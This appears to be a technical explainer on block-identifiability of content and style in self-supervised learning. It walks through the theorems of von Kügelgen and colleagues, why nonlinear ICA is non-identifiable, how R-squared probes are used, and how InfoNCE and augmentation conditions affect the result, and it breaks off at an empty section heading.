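# Block-identifiability of content and style in learned representations, and how R-squared probes test it

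## Content, style and block-identifiability defined

In machine learning, representation learning means training a function to turn raw observations, such as images, into short vectors of numbers. Identifiability theory studies when those numbers recover the quantities that generated the observations, and how much ambiguity remains. Block-identifiability means that the representation captures a group of these quantities as a whole and nothing from outside the group, though it need not separate the group's members from each other. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues introduced the term in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), where they set out to explain why networks trained without labels, on pairs of altered copies of an image, keep some properties of the image and discard others.

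### A rendered object

Suppose, for example, that a program draws one object on a plain background. Three numbers, called latent variables, determine the picture: the object's width c₁, its height c₂ and its hue s. Width and height are measured relative to those of the average object, so they can be negative. The program is the mixing function f, which turns the latent variables into pixels x = f(c₁, c₂, s). Someone who has only the pictures sees neither the latent variables nor f. An encoder g, usually a neural network, works in the opposite direction and turns each picture into a representation.

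If the object is drawn a second time with the same width and height but a different hue, the two pictures are views of one object. The content is the object's shape, c = (c₁, c₂), which stays the same across the views, and the style is its colour, which may change. In practice, the second view usually comes from data augmentation, such as applying a recolouring filter to a photograph. Von Kügelgen and colleagues model the filter as if the renderer had run again with a new style value, x̃ = f(c, s̃).

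The choice of augmentation determines what counts as content and what counts as style. If the pairs had varied in width and kept their hue, hue would be content and width would be style. Content and style can also be statistically dependent. For example, tall objects may tend to be red, and content may even cause style. Most earlier theory assumed independent latent variables, but von Kügelgen and colleagues dropped that assumption.

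### The definition

Call the part of the representation meant for content the content code, ĉ. It has as many coordinates as there are content variables, two in the example. The encoder block-identifies content if there is an invertible function h such that

ĉ = h(c).

In the words of the 2021 paper, ĉ then contains "all and only information about" c. The encoder acts on a picture that depends on shape and hue, so in general ĉ is some function of both, k(c, s). "Only" means that k ignores s, so recolouring the object does not change the code. "All" means that the remaining function of c never gives two different shapes the same code, so the shape is recoverable in principle. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition with a slightly stricter condition on h, which must be a diffeomorphism (an invertible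 function that is smooth in both directions).

Block-identifiability still allows a lot of distortion. Suppose an object has c = (3, 1). The code (c₁ − c₂, c₁ + c₂) rotates the plane of shapes by 45 degrees and stretches it, giving (2, 4). Neither number is the object's width or height, but half their sum is the width, 3, and half their difference is the height, 1. The code (c₁, c₂ + c₁²) bends the plane and gives (3, 10). Subtracting the square of the first number from the second recovers the height. Applying one distortion after the other is also allowed.

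What h may not do is merge shapes. The code (c₁ + c₂, c₁ + c₂) gives (4, 4) for the object (3, 1) and also for the object (2, 2), and no later computation can tell them apart. Squaring the width merges 3 with −3. (Had all widths been positive, squaring would have been harmless; whether a function is invertible depends on the values that content actually takes.)

The code must also exclude style. With the code (c₁, c₂ + s), an object of height 1 and hue 0.5 is indistinguishable from one of height 1.5 and hue 0, so including hue also loses information about height. This happens because a two-number code needs both numbers to describe the shape. A longer code (c₁, c₂, s) would preserve the shape perfectly but still fail, because it includes hue. Predicting content well is therefore only half of the requirement. The definition is also all-or-nothing, so a code that contains one per cent of s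 fails, as does a code that contains only s.

Since h is unknown, no single coordinate of ĉ has a fixed meaning. Two training runs may return codes that are rotated differently, so "coordinate 1 is width" may be true of only one of them. The block as a whole does keep its meaning. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) makes this precise for interventions, which set part of a representation to a chosen value. The paper considers high-level causal models in which each concept is computed from one block. Invertible changes within blocks, followed by a reordering of coordinates, preserve every such model, provided we track which coordinates now belong to which concept. Any other change of representation breaks at least one such model.

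Their smallest counterexample has two binary variables, each its own block, and replaces the first with the exclusive-or of both (1 if they differ, 0 if they agree). Setting the original first variable to 0 now means copying the second code into the first, rather than setting a code to a fixed value. So anyone who edits a block-identified representation should edit the whole block.

### Component-wise and affine recovery

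Every identifiability claim permits a class of distortions. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) give the general form, in which the encoder applied after the mixing function must equal some h from a stated class. Besides the block-wise class, two others appear throughout the literature.

Component-wise identifiability requires each code coordinate to be an invertible function of exactly one latent variable, but the coordinates can be in any order. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes this as ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)), where π is a reordering. It uses the same expression for blocks, with groups of variables in place of single variables and invertible maps of whole groups. Affine identifiability requires ĉ = Ac + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed shift, so it allows linear mixing but no nonlinear distortion.

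The table applies all three to the rendered object, with content (c₁, c₂), both of either sign, and style s.

| Content code ĉ | Component-wise | Affine | Block-wise | Effect of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2c₂, −c₁) | yes | yes | yes | swaps and rescales |
| (c₁ + c₁³, c₂) | yes | no | yes | bends one variable on its own |
| (c₁ − c₂, c₁ + c₂) | no | yes | yes | rotates and stretches |
| (c₁, c₂ + c₁²) | no | no | yes | bends and mixes |
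| (c₁², c₂) | no | no | no | merges opposite widths |
| (c₁, c₂ + s) | no | no | no | lets hue in |

The second and third rows show that neither of the stricter classes contains the other. Yao and colleagues prove that both imply block-identifiability, and the fourth row shows that the converse does not hold. Their paper also gives conditions under which block-identifiability strengthens to each stricter class. If every latent variable forms an invariant block of its own, block-wise recovery becomes component-wise. If the mixing function and the decoder (the learned function from representation back to observation) are polynomials of the same finite degree, recovery becomes affine.

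Papers use these terms differently. Yao and colleagues use "affine-identifiability" only for reordering, rescaling and shifting, which would exclude the third row, and say "block affine" for a general invertible matrix. Joshi and colleagues use "affine" for the general matrix. When comparing two papers, it is safer to look at the formula before the name.

Which class one needs depends on the use. Any invertible function of an object's shape is enough, in principle, to predict its category, but adjusting its width alone requires component-wise recovery.

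### Why identifiability needs assumptions

More pictures and a larger network are not enough to determine the latent variables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. It gives a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = 1, σ = 1 as for μ = 2, σ = 2, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings.

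Latent variables raise the same problem. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover statistically independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources up to order and scale. It can't separate Gaussian sources of equal variance, because their joint distribution is the same after any rotation.

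When the mixing is nonlinear, ICA fails for every choice of source distribution. Georges Darmois had the key construction by the early 1950s, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. Take two observed quantities x₁ and x₂, each a mixture of the true sources. Keep x₁ as the first "source". For the second, take the percentile rank of x₂ among all observations with the same x₁:

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

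Percentile ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 within every such group. The distribution of y₂ is therefore the same for every value of x₁, so y₂ is independent of x₁. But the first component, x₁, is an observation and is still mixed. Starting from almost any other function of x₁ and x₂ would also produce two independent components, so there are infinitely many such solutions. Rescaling each component can even give it the exact distribution of a true source.

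*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) also gives a second counterexample, which can be illustrated with the rendered object. Suppose width and hue are independent. If we convert each to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back, the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, yet each depends on both width and hue. An object at the 84th percentile of width and the 50th of hue gets new values at the 76th percentile on both scales. If only its hue rises to the 84th percentile, the new values move to the 50th and the 92nd. A renderer that takes the new variables and first undoes the rotation would draw the same pictures equally often, so a learner that sees single, unrelated pictures cannot distinguish the true variables from the rotated ones.

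In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. Random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without the true labels.

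Later work avoided the result by adding assumptions, but the result still holds. Time series help because the sources must then also be independent across time lags. An observed auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp or class label, also helps if it changes the distribution of the sources. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) obtains component-wise recovery without either, by restricting the mixing function. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from the negative result.

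Pairs of views also get around this problem, as the rotated variables show. Two views of one object have the same width but different hues, so if a supposed content code falls from the 76th percentile to the 50th between them, it must depend on hue. Under suitable conditions on the data and the training objective, requiring codes to agree across views removes every code that depends on style. This requirement cannot separate width from height, because both stay the same in every pair, and so does any rotation of one into the other. The h in the definition represents this remaining ambiguity.

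### Probes and R-squared

Researchers can directly test whether a trained encoder has achieved ĉ = h(c) only where the true latent variables are known, as they are for rendered objects. They usually use a probe, a regression model that takes the encoder's representation as input and predicts a known latent variable. The encoder is frozen, meaning that training the probe does not change it. The score is the R-squared of the probe's predictions on data held out from its training, because a flexible probe could score well on its training data by memorising it. Joshi and colleagues, for example, train on 80 per cent of the samples and score on the other 20 per cent.

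For true values yᵢ with mean ȳ, and predictions ŷᵢ,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

The numerator is the squared error of the probe. The denominator is the total variation, which is the squared error of always guessing the mean. Suppose four held-out objects have widths 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean is 2.5 and the total variation is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. A probe that predicts 1.2, 1.8, 3.1 and 3.9 has a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10, so R² = 1 − 0.10/5 = 0.98. Now suppose the same objects have hues 3, 1, 4 and 2, again with total variation 5, and a second probe predicts 2.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 from the same code. Its squared error is 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 + 1 = 4.5, so R² is 0.10. Guessing the mean gives an R² of 0. Held-out scores can be negative. For example, predicting the four widths in reverse order, as 4, 3, 2 and 1, gives a squared error of 20 and an R² of −3.

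A test of block-identifiability needs two probes, one from ĉ to the content variables to check that ĉ captures all of the content, and one from ĉ to the style variables to check that it captures only content. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) describes the expected result as a score close to one for content and a significantly lower one for style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues got this result in their simplest simulation, which had five content and five style variables, all independent, mixed by a small neural network. Because h may be nonlinear, they used a nonlinear probe, kernel ridge regression. Averaged over three training runs, R² was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style.

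## Checking whether a training setup can isolate content

Researchers should expect a high content score and a low style score only if the data and the training objective can isolate content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove three theorems, each giving sufficient conditions for isolating content with a different way of training. The theorems describe the best possible solution with unlimited data, so they guarantee nothing about a particular training run. But a researcher can use them to check, before fitting any probe, whether a setup could work in the ideal case.

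### Conditions on the data

Content must be exactly the same in both views. In symbols, the latent variables of the second view follow

p(c̃, s̃ | c, s) = δ(c̃ − c) · p(s̃ | s),

where δ puts all the probability on c̃ = c. With a renderer, one can log the latent variables of both views and confirm that no content variable ever differs. With photographs there is nothing to log, and the assumption rests on the choice of augmentation, as the survey *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes.

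Content variables must be identical in every training pair. A variable that changes in even one per cent of pairs counts as style, and an exact minimiser excludes it. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for images paired with captions. At the optimum, the representation depends only on attributes that captions never omit or alter, however rare the alterations are. In the paper's simulations with independent variables, a probe's R² was near 1 for faithfully described variables and near 0 for omitted ones. Adding noise to variables with probability 0.75 had a similar effect to omitting them. Since that probability is high, the experiment leaves open how real training treats an occasional mismatch.

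The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so two different settings of the latent variables must never produce the same picture. Invertibility fails if one object hides another, if the renderer rotates a plain ball, or if an object is so dark that its hue has no effect. One can check invertibility by training a network with labels to predict every latent variable from the observations. A low held-out score means that either the information is missing or the network is too weak. When von Kügelgen and colleagues ran this check on photographs of a robot arm, they could consistently recover only five of the seven factors; the object's shape and size remained ambiguous. A high score supports invertibility but is little evidence of smoothness. The mixing network in their synthetic experiment has kinks because it uses leaky ReLU activations (straight lines with a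 different slope on each side of zero), so even that test case meets the smoothness condition only loosely.

The latent variables must be continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere on the latent space. That space must include every combination of possible content and style values and be simply connected, meaning that it is in one piece and any loop in it can shrink to a point. Content and style may still be strongly correlated, as long as every combination of height and hue can occur. The condition would fail if hue were an exact function of height, or if no tall object were ever blue. Scatter plots of content against style reveal such empty regions. The theorems do not cover discrete variables such as object category, although the researchers believe the results hold more broadly.

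Finally, every style variable must be able to vary freely in some neighbourhood of its current value. The augmentation picks a random subset A of the style variables and changes only those. Each style variable must belong to at least one subset with positive probability. Given the subset, the density of the new values must be smooth, and positive throughout some region around the old ones. The changes can therefore be small, and a variable never has to change alone, but the variables in a subset must be able to move in every direction. In the synthetic experiment, a separate coin flip decided whether each style variable changed, and the new values came from a normal distribution centred on the old ones.

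A practical check is to take one object, generate a thousand augmented copies and plot their style values. With two style variables, the points should fill a patch around the original object's values, not just a line, a curve or a few isolated points. If a filter always shifts the hue s by exactly 0.2, the quantity sin(2πs/0.2) never changes, so a code can contain this information about style and still agree across views. Rotations by quarter turns have the same problem because they preserve the angle modulo 90 degrees.

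All these conditions also apply when both views are augmented copies, which is the usual practice. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think this helps, because the two copies differ in every variable that either augmentation changed. (Their theorems for encoders refer to conditions (i) to (iv), but the paper lists only three: the ones on mixing, density and style changes. The exact sharing of content is a separate assumption.)

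### Three ways to train

The first theorem concerns a generative model, which is a full statistical model of the pairs. It has its own mixing function f̂, its own distribution of latent variables and its own augmentation process, all of which must meet the conditions above. If the model reproduces the true distribution of pairs,

p̂(x, x̃) = p(x, x̃) for all pairs,

then its inverse f̂⁻¹ block-identifies content. Maximum-likelihood training reaches this equality in the limit of infinite data. The drawback is that generative models of this type are hard to scale to complex images.

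It is simpler to train an encoder directly. If the encoder g is smooth and invertible, it is enough to minimise the disagreement between views in the first n_c coordinates, where n_c is the number of content variables:

L_Align(g) = E‖g(x)₁:ₙ꜀ − g(x̃)₁:ₙ꜀‖².

Comparing codes in this way normally risks collapse, because an encoder that gives every picture the same code produces no disagreement. An invertible encoder cannot collapse like this because it preserves all the information in the picture. Normalizing flows, which are networks built from invertible layers, meet this requirement, but invertibility severely restricts the architecture.

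Most practical encoders are not invertible. For them, the third theorem replaces invertibility with an entropy term. The encoder outputs n_c numbers between 0 and 1 and minimises

L_AlignMaxEnt(g) = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

Here H is differential entropy, which measures how evenly the codes spread out. Its maximum on this range is 0, which only a uniform distribution attains. If one coordinate uses only half of its interval, the entropy falls to log ½ ≈ −0.69 and the loss rises by 0.69. A constant code has an entropy of minus infinity. The minimum loss is therefore 0, and it requires both perfect agreement and uniform codes.

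### The link to InfoNCE

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give two views of one object similar codes and views of different objects dissimilar ones. Its most common objective is InfoNCE. For a batch of K pairs with codes zᵢ and z̃ᵢ, the loss for pair i is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ)/τ) ],

where sim is a similarity measure and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near codes from far ones. If similarity is the negative squared distance, the loss becomes

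‖zᵢ − z̃ᵢ‖²/τ + log Σⱼ exp(−‖zᵢ − z̃ⱼ‖²/τ).

The first term measures the disagreement between views. The second is large when many codes are close to zᵢ, so minimising it spreads the codes out, much as the entropy term does. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore present their third theorem as an explanation of why contrastive learning works. On their account, InfoNCE should isolate whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, given enough other objects for comparison.

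In later work, Cai and colleagues point out that InfoNCE and the alignment-plus-entropy objective need not have the same minimisers. They prove their results for the alignment-plus-entropy objective and test InfoNCE only in experiments.

The temperature can change which code InfoNCE favors. In a simple example, the code has one coordinate between 0 and 1, the views agree perfectly, and there are very many pairs. At τ = 1, after dividing the sum by K, the crowding term averages about −0.15 if the codes are spread evenly, but −0.38 if half are at 0 and half at 1. The two-cluster code therefore has the lower loss, although it destroys nearly all the content. At τ = 0.01 the order reverses, and the averages are about −1.80 for the even spread and −0.69 for the two clusters. Anyone who uses the theorem to justify InfoNCE should therefore report the temperature and the range of the codes.

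Other objectives are less closely connected to the entropy theorem. Barlow Twins aligns the views and removes correlation between code coordinates. The theorem's ideal encoder also minimises the Barlow Twins loss, but an encoder that minimises that loss need not isolate content. BYOL and SimSiam avoid collapse by how they update their networks, and the 2021 paper left open whether this amounts to maximising entropy.

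We should not expect even an ideal contrastive setup for isolating content to preserve distances. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) shows that InfoNCE recovers all latent variables up to a rotation or reflection only if the second view can land in any region of the latent space, wherever the first one lies. Views that share content violate this requirement by design. In the paper's model, where the latent variables lie on a sphere, a map that distorts distances can then attain a strictly lower loss than any map that preserves them. The unknown function h in the definition of block-identifiability therefore probably distorts distances.

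### Why the best code ignores style

The proof works with the map h = g∘f, which goes from the latent variables through the picture to the code. (In the definition, h acted on content alone. That it does so here is what has to be proved.)

The first step is to show that the codes of the two views must agree with probability one. For an invertible encoder, the true inverse f⁻¹ achieves zero disagreement, so every minimiser must achieve it too. For a generative model, the agreement is part of the model, and it carries over to the data because the model's distribution of pairs matches the data's.

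For the entropy objective, the proof must show that a loss of zero is attainable. It does this using Darmois's percentile ranks. In the example of the rendered object, the first code coordinate is the percentile of the object's width, and the second is the percentile of its height among objects of the same width. The object has the same shape in both views, so both views get the same code, and the codes are uniformly distributed over the unit square. This code has zero loss, so any minimiser must also have perfect agreement and uniform codes.

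The second step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose some code coordinate depends on a style variable, so its derivative with respect to that variable is nonzero at some point. By continuity, the derivative keeps its sign nearby, so the coordinate strictly increases or strictly decreases as the style variable crosses a short interval. Two views on opposite sides of the interval's midpoint then get different codes. By continuity, the codes also differ throughout a small region of nearby content and style values. The density and style conditions together give that region positive probability, so the codes differ with positive probability, which contradicts the first step.

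For instance, suppose a code depends on hue only when hue lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and the filter never changes hue by more than 0.01. Most pairs of views have identical codes, but some objects have a hue inside that range and their two views get slightly different codes, so the loss is above zero.

So every style derivative is zero everywhere. To conclude that the code does not depend on style at all, we also need a path within the style space between any two style values, because a function with zero derivative is constant along such a path. Suppose instead that all objects are either reddish or bluish, with a gap in between, and that the filter turns reds into other reds and blues into other blues. The style condition holds around every hue that occurs, but a code could still record "red or blue", because that label has zero derivative and never changes between views. Requiring the style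 space to be in one piece excludes this case.

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) uses the same contradiction to extend the theorem to larger sets of views, each with its own encoder.

The argument requires only that the penalty for encoding style be positive, however small. If a code coordinate contains 0.1·s and the filter changes hue by 0.01, the penalty is (0.001)², or one millionth. Finite training may not remove a dependence with so small a penalty, so an augmentation that meets the condition but barely changes the picture gives little reason to expect a style-free code.

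### Why the content code keeps all the content

The generative model and the invertible encoder together give an invertible map h from (c, s) to (ĉ, ŝ), where ŝ is the rest of the representation. The paper states that the content part is then invertible too. This is not true of invertible maps in general, and showing that it holds here takes two steps.

Consider the Jacobian of h, the matrix of all its partial derivatives. Since ĉ does not depend on s, the block ∂ĉ/∂s is zero and the matrix is block-triangular. Its determinant is therefore a product,

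det J = det(∂ĉ/∂c) · det(∂ŝ/∂s).

The inverse of h is smooth, so det J is never zero, which means neither of its factors is ever zero. A small change of shape therefore always changes the content code.

That still allows two very different shapes to share a content code. Suppose the width c is never zero and the hue s lies between 0 and 1, and let h send (c, s) to (c², s + 10·sign(c)). The diagonal entries of the Jacobian, 2c and 1, are never zero, and h is invertible. But widths c and −c get the same content code, c², and the style code ŝ now records the sign of c. For a given content code, ŝ can therefore lie in two separate intervals, from 10 to 11 and from −10 to −9.

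If the style space is connected, two shapes cannot have the same code ĉ. Suppose they did. Holding the first shape fixed and running through all the styles gives a set of values of ŝ, and doing the same with the second shape gives another set. The sets cannot overlap, because h is invertible. Each is open, because ∂ŝ/∂s is invertible. Together with the sets from any other shapes that share the code, they fill the whole style space, because h reaches every point of the latent space. This is impossible, because a connected space cannot be divided into two or more non-empty open sets that do not overlap.

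The entropy theorem needs a different argument because its encoder has no ŝ. The code is a smooth function of content that maps the content distribution to a uniform one. In one dimension, such a function cannot reverse direction, because the codes would concentrate around the turning point. For the general case, von Kügelgen and colleagues cite an earlier proposition that any differentiable map between two suitable densities is one-to-one.

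Cai and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from almost the same objective. In their theorem the code is only locally invertible, so it distinguishes each content value from its neighbours, but well-separated values may share a code. With two or more content variables this can happen without any fold, just as a strip of paper can wind round a circle more than once and overlap itself. The overlapping layers can add up to a uniform density, so uniform codes do not rule it out. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* still gives the stronger version, with a globally invertible map, but the local version is safer to rely on. For an encoder trained with the entropy objective, theory therefore supports the absence of style more firmly than the full recovery of content, so the content probe has to test that recovery.

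### Style variables that move together

The style condition is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the pictures now have two style variables, the hue of the object s₁ and the hue of the background s₂. A colour filter adds the same random amount t to both:

s̃₁ = s₁ + t, s̃₂ = s₂ + t.

The augmentation changes both style variables in every pair, but it shifts them by the same amount, so the difference s₁ − s₂ stays fixed. If the object starts at 0.3 and the background at 0.5, a shift of 0.2 takes them to 0.5 and 0.7, and the difference is −0.2 both times. The condition fails because the possible new values lie on a line through the old ones and do not fill a neighbourhood of them.

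The theorems then apply to a different division of the latent variables. If we describe the two hues by their difference and their sum, only the sum changes, and it can change freely. The content is now (c₁, c₂, s₁ − s₂). An ideal encoder with three code coordinates recovers the shape together with the hue difference.

The outcome is worse with the two coordinates the designer intended. Any two-number summary of the three unchanging quantities can have zero loss if it spreads evenly, so the code might contain width and the hue difference but drop height.

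Suppose the two hues, s₁ and s₂, are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the code has three coordinates. Probes for shape and for the difference s₁ − s₂ would each score an R² of 1. The best prediction of s₁ from the difference is half the difference plus a constant, so a probe for s₁ alone would score 0.5, as would a probe for s₂ alone.

Computing the covariance matrix of the changes s̃ − s can reveal the problem beforehand. If t has variance 1, all four entries are 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, (1, −1), gives the combination that leaks. This check can miss curved relationships, which require the plot of many copies of one object described above. For example, if an augmentation preserves the product of two variables, the copies of each object lie on a curve, but the covariance matrix of changes pooled across many objects can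 still have full rank.

Letting the two hues also vary separately fixes this. If one pair in ten changes only the object's hue, the difference no longer stays constant, and the condition holds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that ordinary image augmentations tend to change several latent variables in a correlated way, which may break the condition.

### Choosing the size of the code

All three theorems assume that the researcher knows the number of content variables and gives the code that many coordinates. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested other code sizes in their synthetic experiment, which had five content variables. When the code was too small, it encoded a lower-dimensional mixture of the content. With one coordinate and statistically independent variables, the content R² was about 0.2. When the code was too large, the extra coordinates encoded style.

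The entropy term explains why style enters the code. Suppose the code has three coordinates but the content has only two variables. A code that depends on content alone covers a two-dimensional surface inside a three-dimensional cube. The surface has no volume, so the code's differential entropy is minus infinity and its loss is infinite. Any code that fills the cube has a lower loss, and only style can supply the missing variation.

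Suppose hue is spread evenly between 0 and 1, is independent of shape, and is redrawn at random in the second view. If the third coordinate is simply the hue, the disagreement term is 1/6 ≈ 0.17 and the entropy is at its maximum. Squeezing the hue into half the interval reduces the disagreement term to 1/24 ≈ 0.04 but lowers the entropy by 0.69, so encoding the hue in full gives the lower total loss.

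The number of content variables can also be a misleading guide to how many coordinates a code needs. When the researchers made the content variables depend on one another, a single coordinate reached an R² of about 0.4, and three brought it close to 1, because the dependence reduced the number of directions in which content varied. A five-coordinate code therefore had spare capacity and encoded some style, even though there were five content variables. In the image experiments, where the number of content variables was unknown and depended on the augmentation, the researchers used eight coordinates throughout and found the results mostly robust to this choice.

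These findings come from training with a fixed temperature. In *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) let InfoNCE training also adjust the temperature. In their example, two 20-dimensional observations shared two variables. The code had three coordinates, but the learned codes varied in only two dimensions, and the temperature fell towards zero.

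They also prove a general version, which assumes that the encoders can represent any measurable function and that some pair of encoders agrees perfectly while capturing all the shared information. Every minimiser then has exactly the dimension of the shared variables, whatever the size of the code. This is probably because the penalty for disagreement grows in proportion to 1/τ, whereas the benefit of spreading codes over another dimension grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. In the example with hue, the penalty is 0.17 at τ = 1 but about 17 at τ = 0.01. An oversized code is therefore a greater danger when the temperature is fixed and high.

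Without labels, one can still train encoders with several code sizes and compare how well the codes for the two views agree. Under the entropy objective, the codes can agree perfectly only if their size does not exceed the true number of content variables, so disagreement should begin to rise at the first size above that number. Where the latent variables are known, plotting the content and style scores against code size shows the same thing more directly.

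### When the assumptions hold only approximately

The content theorems are exact and include no error bounds. Under them, content that varies even slightly between views counts as style, and if every latent variable varies, no content is left to identify. The objective changes more gradually. Consider a content variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 that shifts by about 0.01 between views. Encoding it adds about 0.0001 to the disagreement between views, compared with 0.17 for a hue that takes a new value in each view. When the code has limited room, the objective should therefore favour encoding the variables that change least. But this arithmetic compares only two codes, and it does not prove that the best code is free of style.

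In *Variance Fingerprints*, Smith (2026) proves a result for content that fluctuates around a stable mean. Each source object has its own recorded augmentation strengths, which determine how much each content variable fluctuates across the object's views. Each variable's log variance is a linear function of these strengths, and the slopes are the variable's "fingerprint".

If the fingerprints all differ, the theorem guarantees that each variable is recovered separately, up to rescaling and shifting, with no style mixed in. Variables with equal fingerprints may remain mixed with one another, but only linearly. In one example, a single strength r gives two position variables the variances eʳ and e²ʳ. The sum and difference of the positions would be correlated for every object with r ≠ 0, which the model does not permit.

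This is a stronger conclusion than block-identifiability, but it requires much more. For each object, the content variables must be independent and normally distributed, and any competing model must share these properties. The means and strengths must also vary enough across objects, in all combinations. Training is different too, because a loss that pulls the views together would suppress the fluctuations that carry the information. Smith's method instead learns to match each view to its source object and fits the predicted variances.

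*Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a general treatment of approximate structure, but for a different kind of structure. Earlier theorems in that line of work divide an observation into three blocks and assume that the blocks are independent given the latent variables. The assumption fails if noise depends on the latent variables and affects several blocks at once. The paper gives the example of a chest X-ray, where how deeply the patient breathes in may depend on the disease and alters many regions of the image together.

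Under the original assumption, one can combine the observed distributions into an operator (the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a matrix) whose eigenvalues show how the middle block depends on the latent variables. Leftover dependence between the blocks perturbs this operator. If the perturbation has size at most P, each eigenvalue moves by at most κP, where κ ≥ 1 measures how strongly the operator can amplify errors.

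If the eigenvalues are far enough apart to remain distinct, the latent variables are still exactly recoverable up to an invertible function. With κ = 2 and a smallest gap of 0.1, for example, P must be below 0.1/(2 × 2) = 0.025. Otherwise, Li and colleagues bound the distance ε between the learned representation and the nearest invertible function of the truth:

ε ≤ (κP + κ̂P̂)/c.

Symbols with hats refer to the learned model. The constant c measures how much the distribution of the middle block changes when the latent variables change. With κ = κ̂ = 2, P = P̂ = 0.03 and c = 1, the error is at most 0.12.

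The exact result is hard to apply to continuous latent variables. If the distribution of the middle block changes continuously with them, the eigenvalues form a continuum with no smallest gap. The error bound is more useful in that case, although its constants depend on the true model, which is known only in simulations. The researchers tested their method on synthetic data that violated the condition for exact recovery, aligning the learned variables with the true ones and measuring R². It scored higher than all five alternatives they tried, including one that assumes independent blocks.

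Neither result covers how much style enters a content code when the views share content only approximately. The bound of Li and colleagues concerns dependence between parts of one observation, so it does not give a tolerance for imperfect augmentations. A researcher can instead simulate content mismatches of different sizes between views and measure how the content and style scores change.

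## Recovering style, and learning from several modalities or domains

The content theorems don't cover the rest of the representation. If an invertible encoder outputs (ĉ, ŝ), alignment between views makes ĉ a function of content alone, but no term in the objective concerns ŝ. Invertibility only requires ŝ to distinguish different styles of the same content, so the theorems allow any ŝ = k(c, s) that does this, even if k encodes style differently for each value of c.

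### A style code that turns with content

Suppose style consists of two numbers, s = (s₁, s₂), such as hue and saturation in standardised units. Both are standard normal and independent of each other and of content. The style code rotates them by an angle that depends on the object's width:

ŝ = R(θ(c)) s.

Let θ be a full turn multiplied by the percentile rank of the width. An object with style (1, 0) then gets the code (0, 1) if its width is at the 25th percentile, and (−1, 0) if its width is at the median.

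Rotation leaves an isotropic normal distribution unchanged, so ŝ has the same distribution at every width and is independent of content. Pairs of views may not reveal the rotation either. Both views have the same width, so their styles are rotated by the same angle. If the augmentation adds isotropic normal noise to the style, pairs of codes then have the same distribution as pairs of true styles.

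Now consider a probe that predicts s from ŝ alone. Undoing the rotation gives s = R(−θ)ŝ, but ŝ carries no information about θ, so the best prediction has to average over all angles:

E[s | ŝ] = E[R(−θ)] ŝ = 0.

The average is zero because sines and cosines cancel over a full turn. Even a perfect nonlinear probe with unlimited data can only predict the mean, so R² = 0. A partial turn reduces R² less. If θ is uniform between −a and a, then R² = (sin a / a)², which is 0.91 when a is 30 degrees and 0.41 when a is 90 degrees.

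Probes from ŝ to content and from ŝ to style both score 0 here, but ŝ still carries information about style. A nonlinear probe given both ĉ and ŝ can compute the angle, undo the rotation and predict style with a score of 1. Tests of a style code should therefore include this joint probe. If it scores well and a probe on ŝ alone does not, the representation contains the style but entangles it with content. A decoder would show the same fault, because changing ĉ with ŝ fixed would change the object's colour.

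A single style variable cannot be rotated. At each width, a smooth invertible code must either increase or decrease with s. If the code also has the same distribution at every width, matching percentile ranks gives only one possible increasing map and one possible decreasing map, and the code cannot jump between them as width varies continuously. Independence from content therefore recovers a single style variable, provided the true style is independent of content. If instead s = c + u, with c and u independent and standard normal, a code that is independent of content recovers u, and a probe predicting s from u reaches an R-squared of only 0.5.

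### One embedding space per augmentation

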